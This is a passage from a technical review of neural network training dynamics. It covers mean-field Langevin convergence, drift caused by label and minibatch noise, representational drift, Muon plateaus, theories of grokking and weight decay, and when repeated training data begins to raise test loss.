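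To predict the very end of training, one can try to solve directly for the equations' steady states instead of following training through time. Celentano and colleagues showed that some of these states correspond to stationary points of a simpler optimization problem. They left open when training approaches these states, and results from statistical physics suggest that it sometimes does not when the loss is non-convex.

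## Accounting for gradient noise and large steps

Most of the equations so far describe weights that follow a smooth path. Real training takes finite steps, usually with gradients computed from a few examples at a time. The finite steps and the gradient noise can each keep the weights moving after gradient flow would have stopped.

### Gaussian noise on every neuron

The easiest noise to analyze is noise added on purpose. Suppose that after each gradient step, every neuron's weights receive an independent Gaussian kick of size √(2ητ), where η is the step size and τ is called the temperature. As the network widens and the steps shrink, the density of neurons follows

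∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ) + τ Δρ

This equation, called mean-field Langevin dynamics, adds a diffusion term to the earlier mean-field equation, which spreads the neurons out. The potential Ψ now includes the weight decay term (λ_W/2)‖ω‖².

Without the noise, training descends the loss L plus the decay penalty. With it, training descends

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + (λ_W/2) ∫ ‖ω‖² ρ dω + τ ∫ ρ log ρ dω

The last term is the negative entropy, which is lower for more spread-out densities. It makes F strictly convex in ρ, so F has only one minimizer:

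ρ*(ω) ∝ exp(−Ψ*(ω)/τ)

Here Ψ* is the potential that ρ* itself creates. In this stationary state the individual neurons keep moving, but their density does not change, so the outputs and the tangent kernel stay constant.

Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently proved that F approaches its minimum exponentially fast. Both assume a log-Sobolev inequality. For any density ρ, let ν be the distribution proportional to exp(−Ψ/τ), where the neurons would settle if the potential stopped changing. The inequality holds with constant c if every density μ satisfies

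D(μ‖ν) ≤ (1/2c) ∫ μ ‖∇ log(μ/ν)‖² dω

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if μ and ν are equal. The integral measures how strongly the dynamics push μ toward ν, so a density far from ν always feels a strong push. If Ψ has deep valleys with high barriers between them, c is tiny, because neurons cross a barrier only after a rare run of favourable kicks.

If the same c works for every ρ, the proof takes three steps:

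1. F falls at a rate of τ² times the integral, with μ = ρ.
2. By the inequality, this rate is at least 2cτ² D(ρ‖ν).
3. Because the loss is convex in ρ, τD(ρ‖ν) is at least F(ρ) − F(ρ*).

The gap F(ρ) − F(ρ*) therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2cτt). Step 3 also provides a way to check progress, since D(ρ‖ν) bounds the gap and depends only on the current density. Nitanda and colleagues connected this bound to the duality gap, a standard measure of convergence in convex optimization.

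Guaranteed convergence becomes very slow at low noise. For the two-class cross-entropy and neurons whose outputs never exceed b in absolute value, Chizat showed that c is at least (λ_W/τ)e^(−2b/τ). With b = 1 and λ_W = 0.01, the gap is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of e within a time of about 370 at τ = 1 and about 24 billion at τ = 0.1. Chizat points out that noiseless training often converges in practice, for reasons this analysis doesn't cover. Requiring bounded outputs also excludes the standard neuron aσ(w · x) with a trainable a.

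Lowering the temperature τ during training removes the bias that the entropy term introduces. Chizat's guarantee holds only if τ falls as slowly as 1/log t, and the gap between the loss and its minimum then shrinks only at a rate of (log log t)/log t. In a small test that matched 50 particles to a target distribution, a much faster schedule, τ = 20/(t + 1), still consistently did better than noiseless descent.

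A stationary distribution can also predict the test error at the end of noisy training. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks of 512 neurons learning the parity of a few input coordinates. Their basic theory treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, each affected only by the average of the others. It predicted roughly how many examples the network needed to begin learning features, but greatly underestimated how much the test error then improved. In the trained networks, a few neurons had aligned strongly with the target while most stayed near their starting state. When they let the variance of the weights differ between input coordinates, the theory matched the measured errors.

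### Drift from minibatches and noisy labels

Gaussian noise perturbs the weights equally in all directions. Minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than others, because the gradient on example j is rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where rⱼ is the residual, and this points in a direction that changes the output on that example. When a network fits clean data exactly, the residuals are zero and there is no minibatch noise, but adding fresh errors to the labels keeps both from vanishing.

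Such noise can still move the weights between solutions with identical outputs. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, give a simple example: a network f(x) = w₂w₁x learns from targets y = x + noise, where the input and the noise both have variance one. Every pair of weights with w₂w₁ = 1 is equally good. Gradient flow leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so it stops wherever it first reaches this curve. But a stochastic gradient step on the loss (y − w₂w₁x)² multiplies w₁² − w₂² by

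1 − 4η²r²x²

Near the curve, r²x² averages about one. With η = 0.01, the difference therefore takes about 2,500 steps to shrink by a factor of e, while the product w₂w₁ reaches one within a few dozen steps. If training reaches the curve at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½, the weights then drift to w₁ = w₂ = 1. The function stays f(x) = x during this drift, but the factor w₁² + w₂² in the tangent kernel falls from 4.25 to 2.

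For small steps, the average effect resembles descending a modified loss:

L + (η/4) · (mean squared length of the minibatch gradient)

L is the same for all equally good solutions, so the weights drift toward those with less gradient noise. Arditi and colleagues used this drift to predict the solutions of larger linear networks. For example, if the label noise in one coordinate has 16 times the variance of the noise in another, the first layer's singular value should be twice as large for the noisier coordinate. Trained networks closely matched the predictions, although nobody has proved that training must end at the predicted solutions. The choice of optimizer can also change which solution training reaches. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise, the adaptive optimizer Adam has an implicit preference better suited to sparse solutions.

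The same imbalance between layers explains why label noise can end lazy training. In the wide linear networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, each neuron starts with much larger weights in the first layer than in the second. Once the noise has made the first-layer weights small too, the neurons quickly turn toward the target, although the proof for this second stage uses gradient descent without noise. They also trained a wide image classifier on 64 images. Its loss followed that of the linearized model without label noise but not with it, and the noise also shrank the first-layer weights. This is good evidence that the noise ended lazy training in this experiment, but 64 images are too few to show much about generalization.

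### Label noise in the mean-field limit

In *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, Takakura and Suzuki (2024) derived how label noise affects the features of an infinitely wide network. They assume that the second layer trains so much faster than the first that it is always at its optimum. The second layer then performs regression with a kernel, the average of σ(w · x)σ(w · x′) over neurons, and training the first layer amounts to choosing that kernel.

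They measure the complexity of this kernel by its degrees of freedom,

Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + λₐ)

where sₖ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n, and λₐ is the strength of the second layer's weight decay. An eigenvalue far above λₐ contributes about one and an eigenvalue far below it about zero, so the sum roughly counts the directions in which the second layer can easily fit labels.

If the training labels contain fixed errors, the first layer's objective rewards more degrees of freedom because they make the errors easier to fit, so feature learning can increase overfitting. Takakura and Suzuki designed a procedure with the opposite effect. At every step, it adds fresh noise to the labels, fits the second layer to the noisy labels, and updates the first layer using the original labels. On average, this adds a penalty proportional to the noise variance times the degrees of freedom.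 If the first layer's update also used the noisy labels, the average effect would again reward more degrees of freedom, so the result does not directly apply to ordinary training with label noise.

With Gaussian noise on the first layer, the procedure converges exponentially to the minimum of the penalized objective, up to an error of order η + 1/N. As in the other Langevin results, the guaranteed rate becomes exponentially small as the regularization weakens. The theorem also requires at least as many network outputs as training examples, which few networks have. Takakura and Suzuki's experiment trained a single-output network of 2,000 neurons to learn the product of two of 15 coordinates. Fixed label errors increased the degrees of freedom, while fresh noise reduced both the degrees of freedom and the test loss, so the effect does not seem to depend on having that many outputs.

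### Representational drift

Noise can make the weights wander among neighbouring solutions even when none is preferable to the others. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for long-term changes in neural responses while performance stays stable. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) calculated the rate of drift for several linear networks trained on a continuing stream of examples.

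The calculation splits the motion near a solution into two parts. The loss quickly corrects movement that changes the output but does not oppose movement along the set of solutions. In these networks, the noise along that set is exactly zero at a solution and appears only because the weights fluctuate slightly around the set. The rate of random wandering per step is therefore proportional to η³. Leaving out constants, at η = 0.01 this wandering takes on the order of a million steps, compared with 10,000 for the directed drift toward lower gradient noise.

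The input components that the network has learned to ignore are a major source of this noise. Consider a linear autoencoder, which compresses d input coordinates into p hidden ones and then reconstructs the input. If the ignored components all have the same small variance v, the hidden representation rotates at a rate of about

(η³v²/32)(p − 1)(d − p)

A larger hidden layer can rotate in more directions, but it ignores fewer input components. The theory therefore predicts that the drift first rises and then falls as p grows, reaching zero at p = d. Pashakhanloo tested this on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 coordinates. The measured drift rose, then fell to zero at p = 20, closely matching a version of the formula that used the data's actual variances. Two networks with brain-inspired learning rules behaved the same way.

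With strong Gaussian noise added directly to the weights, drift instead kept increasing with layer size. How drift changes with layer size may therefore help identify the source of the noise. The formulas apply only to linear networks with small learning rates, but stronger task-irrelevant noise also sped up drift in a simulated nonlinear network.

### Steps that do not shrink with the gradient

Movement can also continue without noise if the optimizer takes large steps. The idealized Muon optimizer in Kumar's study sets every nonzero singular value of a layer's gradient matrix to one. For a first layer with d inputs and N neurons, the step then usually has length η√min(d, N), however small the gradient is.

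In the earlier linear example, the error along the first direction jumps between about η/2 and −η/2, which keeps the loss at or above μ₁η²/4, so halving η reduces this floor to a quarter of its value. The error along a weaker direction k shrinks by a fraction 2μₖ/μ₁ per step, whatever η is. With that example's values, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0.0001, the error along the second direction takes 5,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

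#### The mean-field theorem

Kumar also proved that a nonlinear network can learn the right directions during a plateau. The network has infinitely many rectified linear neurons and fixed output weights, and it trains on the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs. A teacher network with r perpendicular neurons generates the targets. The proof requires an input dimension of at least 64r and at least r + 400, a small output scale α, and initial weights that are large compared with the step size.

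Kumar finds which input directions the output f depends on by averaging the matrix ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ over inputs, where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. At the start, this averaged matrix is the same in all directions. The theorem guarantees that its r leading eigenvectors come to span exactly the teacher's subspace while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value. The loss falls only later, by at least 3% of the target's variance.

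The small output scale keeps the network's output small, so the output has little effect on the loss. It also shrinks the gradient, which would slow gradient descent at the same learning rate, but Muon moves the weights just as far as before. "Exactly" refers to the ranking of the directions. The leading eigenvalues may be only slightly larger than the others, so the network may still depend substantially on irrelevant directions.

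The two-step oscillation that Kumar observed in finite networks does not follow from the theorem. The theorem's plateau results from the small output scale, whether or not the loss oscillates. The theorem also does not apply to the 15 configurations that Kumar examined most closely, because they had only 100 input coordinates.

#### Finite networks and frozen layers

Evidence that learning continues during the oscillation therefore comes from the experiments. In 29 of the 33 finite-network configurations, alignment with the least well-learned teacher direction was still rising in the second half of training. In the other four, it had settled by the midpoint. The method did not succeed in the three rectified linear configurations with at least 16 teacher directions, where this alignment was still below 0.2 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

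Kumar also tested whether the learned directions were useful by restricting the first-layer weights to them and refitting the output weights. In the six cleanest rectified linear configurations, the resulting training loss was 5 to 11 times lower than the plateau loss.

Interventions on deep networks give the clearest evidence about what sustains the plateau. Kumar froze every layer after the first in networks 4 to 24 layers deep. In almost all runs, the loss averaged over the oscillation stayed within 5% of its starting value, while alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In eight-layer networks, freezing the later layers partway through training started a plateau, and unfreezing them ended it. When the later layers trained with smaller steps than the first layer, alignment kept rising as the loss fell.

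Practical versions of Muon use momentum and only approximate the singular-value replacement. In the deep networks, the approximation and the momentum settings Kumar tried disrupted the combination of flat loss and rising alignment, so it is unclear how often such plateaus occur in ordinary Muon training.

### Telling functional drift from representational drift

Turning toward a teacher's directions can eventually change the function a network computes, whereas the rotations in the autoencoder only represent the same function differently. A measured change in the hidden representation could come from either process.

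Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much the hidden representation of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix Q and the second by Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, and they used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant. If the total squared weight is as small as possible, however, the data determine all the similarities h(x) · h(x′) between hidden representations, and only rotations and reflections remain free. They also showed that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the representation in a similar way, while robustness to input noise and low test error do not. After long training with weight decay or noise, further drift may therefore be mostly rotation. In Pashakhanloo's nonlinear network,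 trained with weight decay, individual neurons came to respond to different inputs but the similarities stayed stable, which fits this pattern.

To classify drift in a real network, one can save checkpoints and compare their outputs on new inputs. Gradient noise makes the outputs fluctuate even if the function isn't drifting. As the checkpoints get further apart, the difference in their outputs levels off if it comes only from these fluctuations, but usually keeps growing if the function is drifting. The next step is to compare the similarities h(x) · h(x′) between checkpoints, since these do not change if the representation rotates or neurons exchange roles.

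| Outputs on new inputs | Hidden similarities | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Neurons rotate or exchange roles | Stationary state of mean-field Langevin dynamics |
| Same | Changed | Same function, different internal geometry | w₂w₁x under label noise |
| Changed | Same | New function from the same features | Lazy training |
| Changed | Changed | New function and new features | Neurons turning toward a target direction |

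The mean-field equations can predict changes in the outputs and the similarities, but not which neurons exchange roles. Drift that leaves the function unchanged can still affect later training. In the w₂w₁x example, such drift reduced the tangent kernel by about half, so the network would initially respond about half as fast to a new target.

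## Predicting delayed generalization

Researchers have traced the delay in grokking to two processes, which can occur together. A nearly lazy network changes its features slowly, and weight decay slowly removes the parts of the weights that the training data do not determine.

### A quadratic target without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues isolated slow feature learning by leaving out weight decay. In their two-layer network all the output weights stay at one, so that

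f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x), with σ(z) = z + (ε/2)z²

The target is y = ½(β · x)² for a fixed vector β, and the d input coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Two averages over neurons determine the output:

w̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ and M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

f(x) = αw̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

They also determine the test loss, which is the sum of three terms:

¼(|β|²/d − αε Tr M/d)² + (1/2d²) ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖² + (α²/d)|w̄|²

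The first term is large if the weights have the wrong overall size (Tr M is their average squared length). The second measures how far M is from pointing along β. The third penalizes any linear component in the output, because the target has the same value at x and −x and so has none.

At the start, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix. The tangent kernel then has eigenvalue 1/d for linear functions and 2ε²/d² for most quadratic ones. With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network learns linear functions 200 times as fast as most quadratic ones. It therefore first fits its training examples with a linear function, which lowers the training loss and raises the test loss. Later M turns toward ββᵀ, w̄ shrinks, and the test loss falls.

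Grokking through this sequence is possible only when the number of training examples falls between two thresholds. Regression with the initial kernel needs about d²/(2ε²) examples to learn the target, which is 20,000 here, while a network that learns features needs closer to d. In one set of runs, the network never generalized from 50 examples, generalized late from 120, and generalized without delay from 500.

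### What sets the delay

The quadratic σ makes each neuron's velocity a linear function of its own weights, so w̄ and M obey equations of their own. With the learning rate proportional to N/α², which allows a fair comparison between output scales, these are

dw̄/dt = −(1/α)(b + εSw̄)

dM/dt = −(1/α)[bw̄ᵀ + w̄bᵀ + ε(SM + MS)]

where b = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ and S = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ. Both rates are proportional to the residuals and to 1/α. If α is ten times larger, M needs about ten times as much accumulated residual to change by the same amount. The fit to the training data does not slow down, because the factor α in the output cancels the 1/α.

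In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. If α is very large, training stays lazy and the network never generalizes well.

The other influence is how well the initial kernel suits the target. Kumar and colleagues measure this with the kernel-target alignment,

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²)

where K₀ is the initial tangent kernel on the test inputs, y lists their targets, and ‖K₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If y lies along a single eigenvector, the alignment is that eigenvector's eigenvalue divided by ‖K₀‖. A poorly aligned target leaves residuals that shrink slowly, so more residual accumulates and the features change more. In the quadratic problem, lowering ε reduces the alignment. This lengthened the delay but also lowered the final test loss, since the network had to learn good features to fit its data at all.

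Kumar and colleagues also varied the alignment directly, by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels for random inputs. The network generalized at once when the labels were the first eigenvector, late when they were the 70th, and not at all when they were the 100th. These results establish what lengthens the delay, but Kumar and colleagues say they have no sharp prediction of the training time or sample size at which grokking occurs.

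Their examples do rule out one simple explanation, that networks generalize late because their weights must first shrink. The weights grew during grokking both on the quadratic target and in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 without weight decay. (Modular addition keeps only the remainder of the sum, so 20 + 5 modulo 23 is 2.)

### Output scale in larger experiments

Kumar and colleagues then varied α in two settings where others had seen grokking. On MNIST, lowering α to 0.0001 removed the delay without changing the size of the initial weights. In a one-layer Transformer trained on modular addition, the delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15.

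The Transformer result is now doubtful evidence about lazy training. That network used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with weight decay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) points out that AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the output by α barely changes the early steps. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. At α = 0.15, it makes the steps 44 times larger. It also speeds up weight decay 44-fold, because common implementations multiply the decay by the learning rate.

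When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the trend reversed and networks with larger α generalized sooner. They attribute this to sharper output probabilities. The hidden representations also changed throughout training, which doesn't fit an early lazy phase.

The same problem may affect another of Kumar and colleagues' Transformer experiments. Increasing the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then increasing α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. If they rescaled the learning rate by 1/α², the second change lowered the product of learning rate and weight decay to 64% of its value before either change, which could have restored the delay by itself. The experiments with plain gradient descent and squared error don't have this problem.

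### The switch that weight decay causes

Weight decay shrinks the weights, which lowers the effective output scale and can end lazy training. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied when this happens in networks that are homogeneous of degree D, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^D. They start training from weights cθ₀, with c large and an initial output of zero, and use weak weight decay λ_W.

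At first the weights shrink without changing direction much. Write them as θ = s(θ₀ + δ), where s = c · e^(−λ_W t) is their current size and δ is a small change in direction. Then

f(x) ≈ s^D ∇f₀(x) · δ

This is the linearized model with output scale s^D, which falls to one when s does, at

t = (log c)/λ_W

For c = 100 and λ_W = 0.001, this is about 4,600. With D = 2, the output scale is 10,000 at the start, 100 halfway through and 1 at the end.

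Lyu and colleagues proved that for large c the network makes the same predictions as the kernel solution until just before this time. On regression problems, the kernel solution is the smallest change in the linearized model's weights that fits the data. On classification problems, it is the kernel classifier with the largest margin. By a slightly later time, the weights approach a stationary point of a different problem, that of fitting the data with the smallest total squared weight. The switch looks sudden because the output scale passes through 1 in a time of about 1/λ_W, after a wait log c times as long.

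The switch can improve or worsen generalization, depending on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple linear-output network on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates each, three of which determined the class. The early solution used all the coordinates and generalized poorly, while the late one relied mainly on a few and reached 100% test accuracy. When they instead chose data that suited the early solution, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50% late in training, an effect they call "misgrokking".

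The formula also gives a reasonable estimate in a small test. A factorized model was trained on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table and tested on the rest. With c = 10, λ_W = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts the switch after 230,000 steps. The model fitted its training entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million. The prediction is too early by a factor of about four, which is not surprising because the theorem is about very large c.

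The proof requires smooth neurons and gradient flow. It also establishes only a stationary point, which may not have the smallest possible weights. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) concludes that the proof alone does not establish grokking, and lists as an open problem a full proof that the switch from lazy to rich training causes delayed generalization.

### The residual that weight decay leaves

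Lyu and colleagues' theorem gives the time of the switch but does not describe how the features change. Pracher and colleagues start from the small error that weight decay leaves on the training data. For a homogeneous network of degree D, the output satisfies ∇f(x) · θ = D f(x). Adding weight decay to gradient flow on the squared error therefore gives

dr/dt = −(K/n)r − Dλ_W(r + y)

since r + y is the list of outputs. Suppose the kernel stays roughly constant while the network fits its data. Along a mode where K/n has eigenvalue λ, the residual then settles at

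r = −[Dλ_W/(λ + Dλ_W)] y

The fraction in brackets is the part of the target left unfitted. Pracher and colleagues get the same fraction using the eigenvalues of K and a normalized decay. With D = 2 and a decay of 0.001, 0.2% of the target is unfitted for a mode with eigenvalue 1, and 67% for a mode with eigenvalue 0.001. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because a prediction is correct as long as the right class has the largest output.

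The remaining residual drives the kernel through the third-order tensor K₃. In a two-layer rectified linear network, weight decay also shrinks the kernel at a rate of 2λ_W. For a single mode that the target contains, Pracher and colleagues reduce this to

dλ/dt = −ar − 2λ_Wλ

where a measures how strongly a residual along the mode changes the kernel along the same mode. They assume that a is positive and roughly constant and that other modes have little influence. Because the residual adjusts quickly to the current λ, substituting its settled value gives

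dλ/dt = 2λ_W [ay/(λ + 2λ_W) − λ]

Every term contains the factor λ_W, so the kernel changes on a timescale of 1/λ_W, or 1/(ηλ_W) steps at learning rate η.

For example, suppose that ay = 1, λ_W = 0.001, and λ = 0.3 when the network has fitted its data. If the network generalizes once λ reaches 0.8, it does so about 230 units of time later, which is 2,300 steps at η = 0.1. During this wait, the fitted part of the target rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so it is hard to tell from the training loss that this part of the kernel has more than doubled. Halving the decay roughly doubles the wait.

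Test accuracy can jump even though the mode strength λ grows smoothly. A test prediction becomes correct only when the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, and this may happen for many test examples at similar values of λ.

Too much decay prevents generalization altogether. The mode stops growing at

λ = −λ_W + √(λ_W² + ay)

In the example, this limit falls below 0.8 once λ_W exceeds 0.225. The network can still generalize when λ_W is just under 0.225, but the time required grows without bound as λ_W approaches that value.

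### Tests on modular addition

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, each for 24,000 full-batch updates, using an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. They also trained 1,890 one-block Transformers on a 42 × 45 grid for 60,000 updates. In both grids, networks with a small product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ_W, fitted their training data but did not generalize before training ended. Larger products led to grokking, and very strong decay or large learning rates prevented a lasting fit.

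They compared the grids with several theoretical curves, only some of which were real predictions:

| Comparison | What the data determined |
|---|---|
| Two-layer boundary between memorizing and grokking, full formula | Four constants, from 53 boundary points |
| Same boundary, η = A/λ_W | A, from 34 points |
| Decay too strong for the features to grow enough | Nothing further, since it follows from the four constants |
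| Decay too strong to fit the training data | The position of the boundary |
| Largest stable learning rate | The position of the boundary |
| Transformer boundary, η = A/λ_W | A, from 16 points |
| Time to generalize proportional to 1/(ηλ_W), both grids | Not the slope, which the theory fixes in advance |

The last comparison is the best test, and the measured times followed the predicted proportionality in both grids. The typical Transformer that grokked reached 80% test accuracy after about 0.92/(ηλ_W) updates, even though Transformers are not homogeneous and so the derivation doesn't strictly cover them. The slope of the two-layer boundary matched less closely. It was −1.17 on logarithmic axes at weak decay, where the simple law gives −1.

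The four fitted constants are weak evidence for the feedback itself. In the fit, λ has to grow by only 0.03% before the network generalizes, and an extra factor of 25 lengthens the time this takes. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat the constants as effective values rather than measurements of the kernel.

Two smaller experiments give direct evidence that the kernel changes. In a network of width 256 trained on addition modulo 97, the kernel between output classes has a periodic structure that matches the task. After scaling to remove changes in the kernel's overall size, this structure still strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

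They also changed the kernel in 40 pairs of networks, where both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and data. During the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair received an extra penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of a trained network. Those networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The theory predicts this speedup, because a mode that starts stronger needs to grow less. However, the penalty changed many modes at once, so the experiment does not test the one-mode equation closely.

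### The same delay with fixed features

A small example shows how weight decay produces the same delay with fixed features. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to add two numbers from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights moved quickly to about (0, 2), where the model fits the example but adds other numbers wrongly. Weight decay then moved them slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers almost correctly. The training loss was very low after 10 steps, but the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall.

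Xu and colleagues proved that delayed generalization happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, for any fixed set of features. If there are more features than examples, fitting the data quickly corrects only the weight directions that affect the training outputs. In the remaining directions, only weight decay shrinks the random starting weights, leaving a fraction (1 − ηλ_W)^t of them after t steps. With many more features than examples, these starting weights can keep the test error high until weight decay has removed them.

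Their bounds give explicit numbers. With 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features, η = 1 and λ_W = 0.0001, the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. If the smallest kernel eigenvalue is taken from the standard random-matrix estimate, the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps. When Xu and colleagues varied the weight decay, sample size and initial scale in experiments, the measured times followed the bounds. Two-layer networks with both layers trained showed similar trends.

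The timing results from Pracher and colleagues' 9,450 networks therefore don't show that feature learning caused the delay. But Pracher and colleagues do give a separate reason to doubt a fixed-feature explanation for modular addition. They cite Mohamadi and colleagues (2024), who showed that the early kernel can need far more examples on this task than a network with learned features. A network that generalizes from fewer examples than its initial kernel needs must have changed its features at some point, though we can't infer when from this.

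Measuring the scaled kernel shows whether the features changed between fitting and generalization, but not whether that change caused the improvement. Pracher and colleagues cite image-classification experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which a substantial change in the kernel came well before test performance improved. Kernel-target alignment on held-out inputs is more informative because, if better features are responsible, it should rise as the network generalizes.

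To test whether delayed generalization depends on further feature learning, one can save a checkpoint when the network has just fitted its training data, then train the model linearized around that checkpoint with the same weight decay. If the linearized model generalizes as well and as soon as the full network, later feature learning was unnecessary. If it continues to generalize poorly while the full network improves, the later change in features was needed.

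### Norm minimization, stages and phase transitions

Musat proved that, for squared error, smooth networks and vanishing weight decay, a network that has fitted its data stays close to the set of weights with zero loss. Near that set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the weights close but barely moves them along the set. Weight decay moves them along it in the direction that shrinks them fastest.

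Pracher and colleagues derive largely the same motion from the residual, which is proportional to λ_W. The residual's pull on the weights cancels the part of the decay that would worsen the fit. This pull is small, but over a time of 1/λ_W it can change the kernel substantially.

Musat's account also suggests why smaller weights can mean better features. Assume that the second layer always fits the labels with the smallest possible weights. Minimizing the total squared weight then means minimizing

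‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

where W₁ contains the first-layer weights, H lists the hidden neurons' outputs on the training examples, and Y lists their labels. The second term is small if the labels lie along strong directions of HHᵀ, so the network can reduce it by aligning its hidden representation with the labels.

Musat simulated only the first layer under this assumption, on addition modulo 37, with the training loss at exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. The representation also developed the circular patterns that real networks learn on this task. This is good evidence that the slow movement of the first layer is enough to cause grokking, at least in a wide two-layer network.

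Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, adds a description of how the features appear, in three stages:

1. The output layer fits the labels using random hidden features.
2. Each hidden neuron learns a feature independently, by climbing an energy function whose local maxima are the possible features.
3. The neurons begin to interact, and the gradient shifts toward features that are still missing.

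Weight decay connects the first two stages. Ridge regression on fixed features leaves a fraction λ_W/(s + λ_W) of the target unfitted along a direction with eigenvalue s, which is Pracher and colleagues' formula with D = 1. The gradient from this unfitted part carries information about the labels to the hidden neurons. Tian's stages describe which features emerge, which a single-mode equation cannot do.

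Other researchers compare grokking to a phase transition such as the freezing of water. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies a cubic target and modular addition using a theory in which the kernel adapts to the data. After grokking, the network is in a state like the mixed phase of ice and water, and its internal representations differ sharply from those before the transition. Unlike a smoothly growing mode, a phase transition explains why the change can be abrupt, but comparing the states before and after doesn't give the number of training steps between them.

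Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explicitly separate which solution should be favoured with enough data from when the optimizer moves to it. To predict the first, they rank solutions by how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost minimal loss shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Bayesian theory favours solutions where the volume shrinks slowly, and their estimates of this rate tracked the onset of generalization in trained networks.

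Gradient noise offers one way to calculate that time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the memorizing state as a valley that the weights leave only after a rare run of favourable noise. The logarithm of the escape time is then proportional to B/η, where B is the batch size. At a fixed learning rate, the delay would therefore grow exponentially with B, whereas a delay set by 1/(ηλ_W) would not depend on B. The evidence so far comes mainly from a minimal model with deliberately trapped networks. Minibatch noise is not necessary for grokking, because Kumar, Lyu, Pracher and their colleagues all observed it with full-batch gradient descent.

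## Predicting when repeated training data starts to hurt

In grokking, long training eventually improves performance on test data. But when a network trains for a long time on a fixed data set, the test loss can also reach a minimum and then rise while the training loss keeps falling. Anyone training such a network needs to know when to stop. This matters more for language models as high-quality text becomes scarce relative to computing power, because developers then have to train on the same text several times.

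### Language models on a fixed text

Yang and colleagues trained language models on parts of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and measured the loss on 10 million held-out tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a constant learning rate and no weight decay. A model with 85 million parameters reached its lowest held-out loss after 14 epochs on 10 million tokens, or about 1,100 updates, and after 9 epochs on 100 million tokens, or about 6,900 updates. With ten times as much text, the model therefore trained for roughly six times as many updates before reaching its lowest loss.

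Model size mattered more. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping point fell from 21 epochs to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. Each count comes from only one or two runs, but both trends were fairly regular.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found a similar effect outside language. The usual power-law improvement with more training no longer held after too many passes over the same data. Data augmentation, which alters the examples between passes, restored it.

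### A model with fixed features

To explain the rise, Yang and colleagues analyzed a simpler model in which an input has many independent Gaussian components ψₖ(x), with variances λₖ. The target is a weighted sum of these components, Σₖ w*ₖψₖ(x), plus noise if the labels are noisy. The model sees only N fixed random mixtures of them and trains one weight wᵢ for each:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x), where φᵢ(x) = Σₖ Aᵢₖ ψₖ(x)

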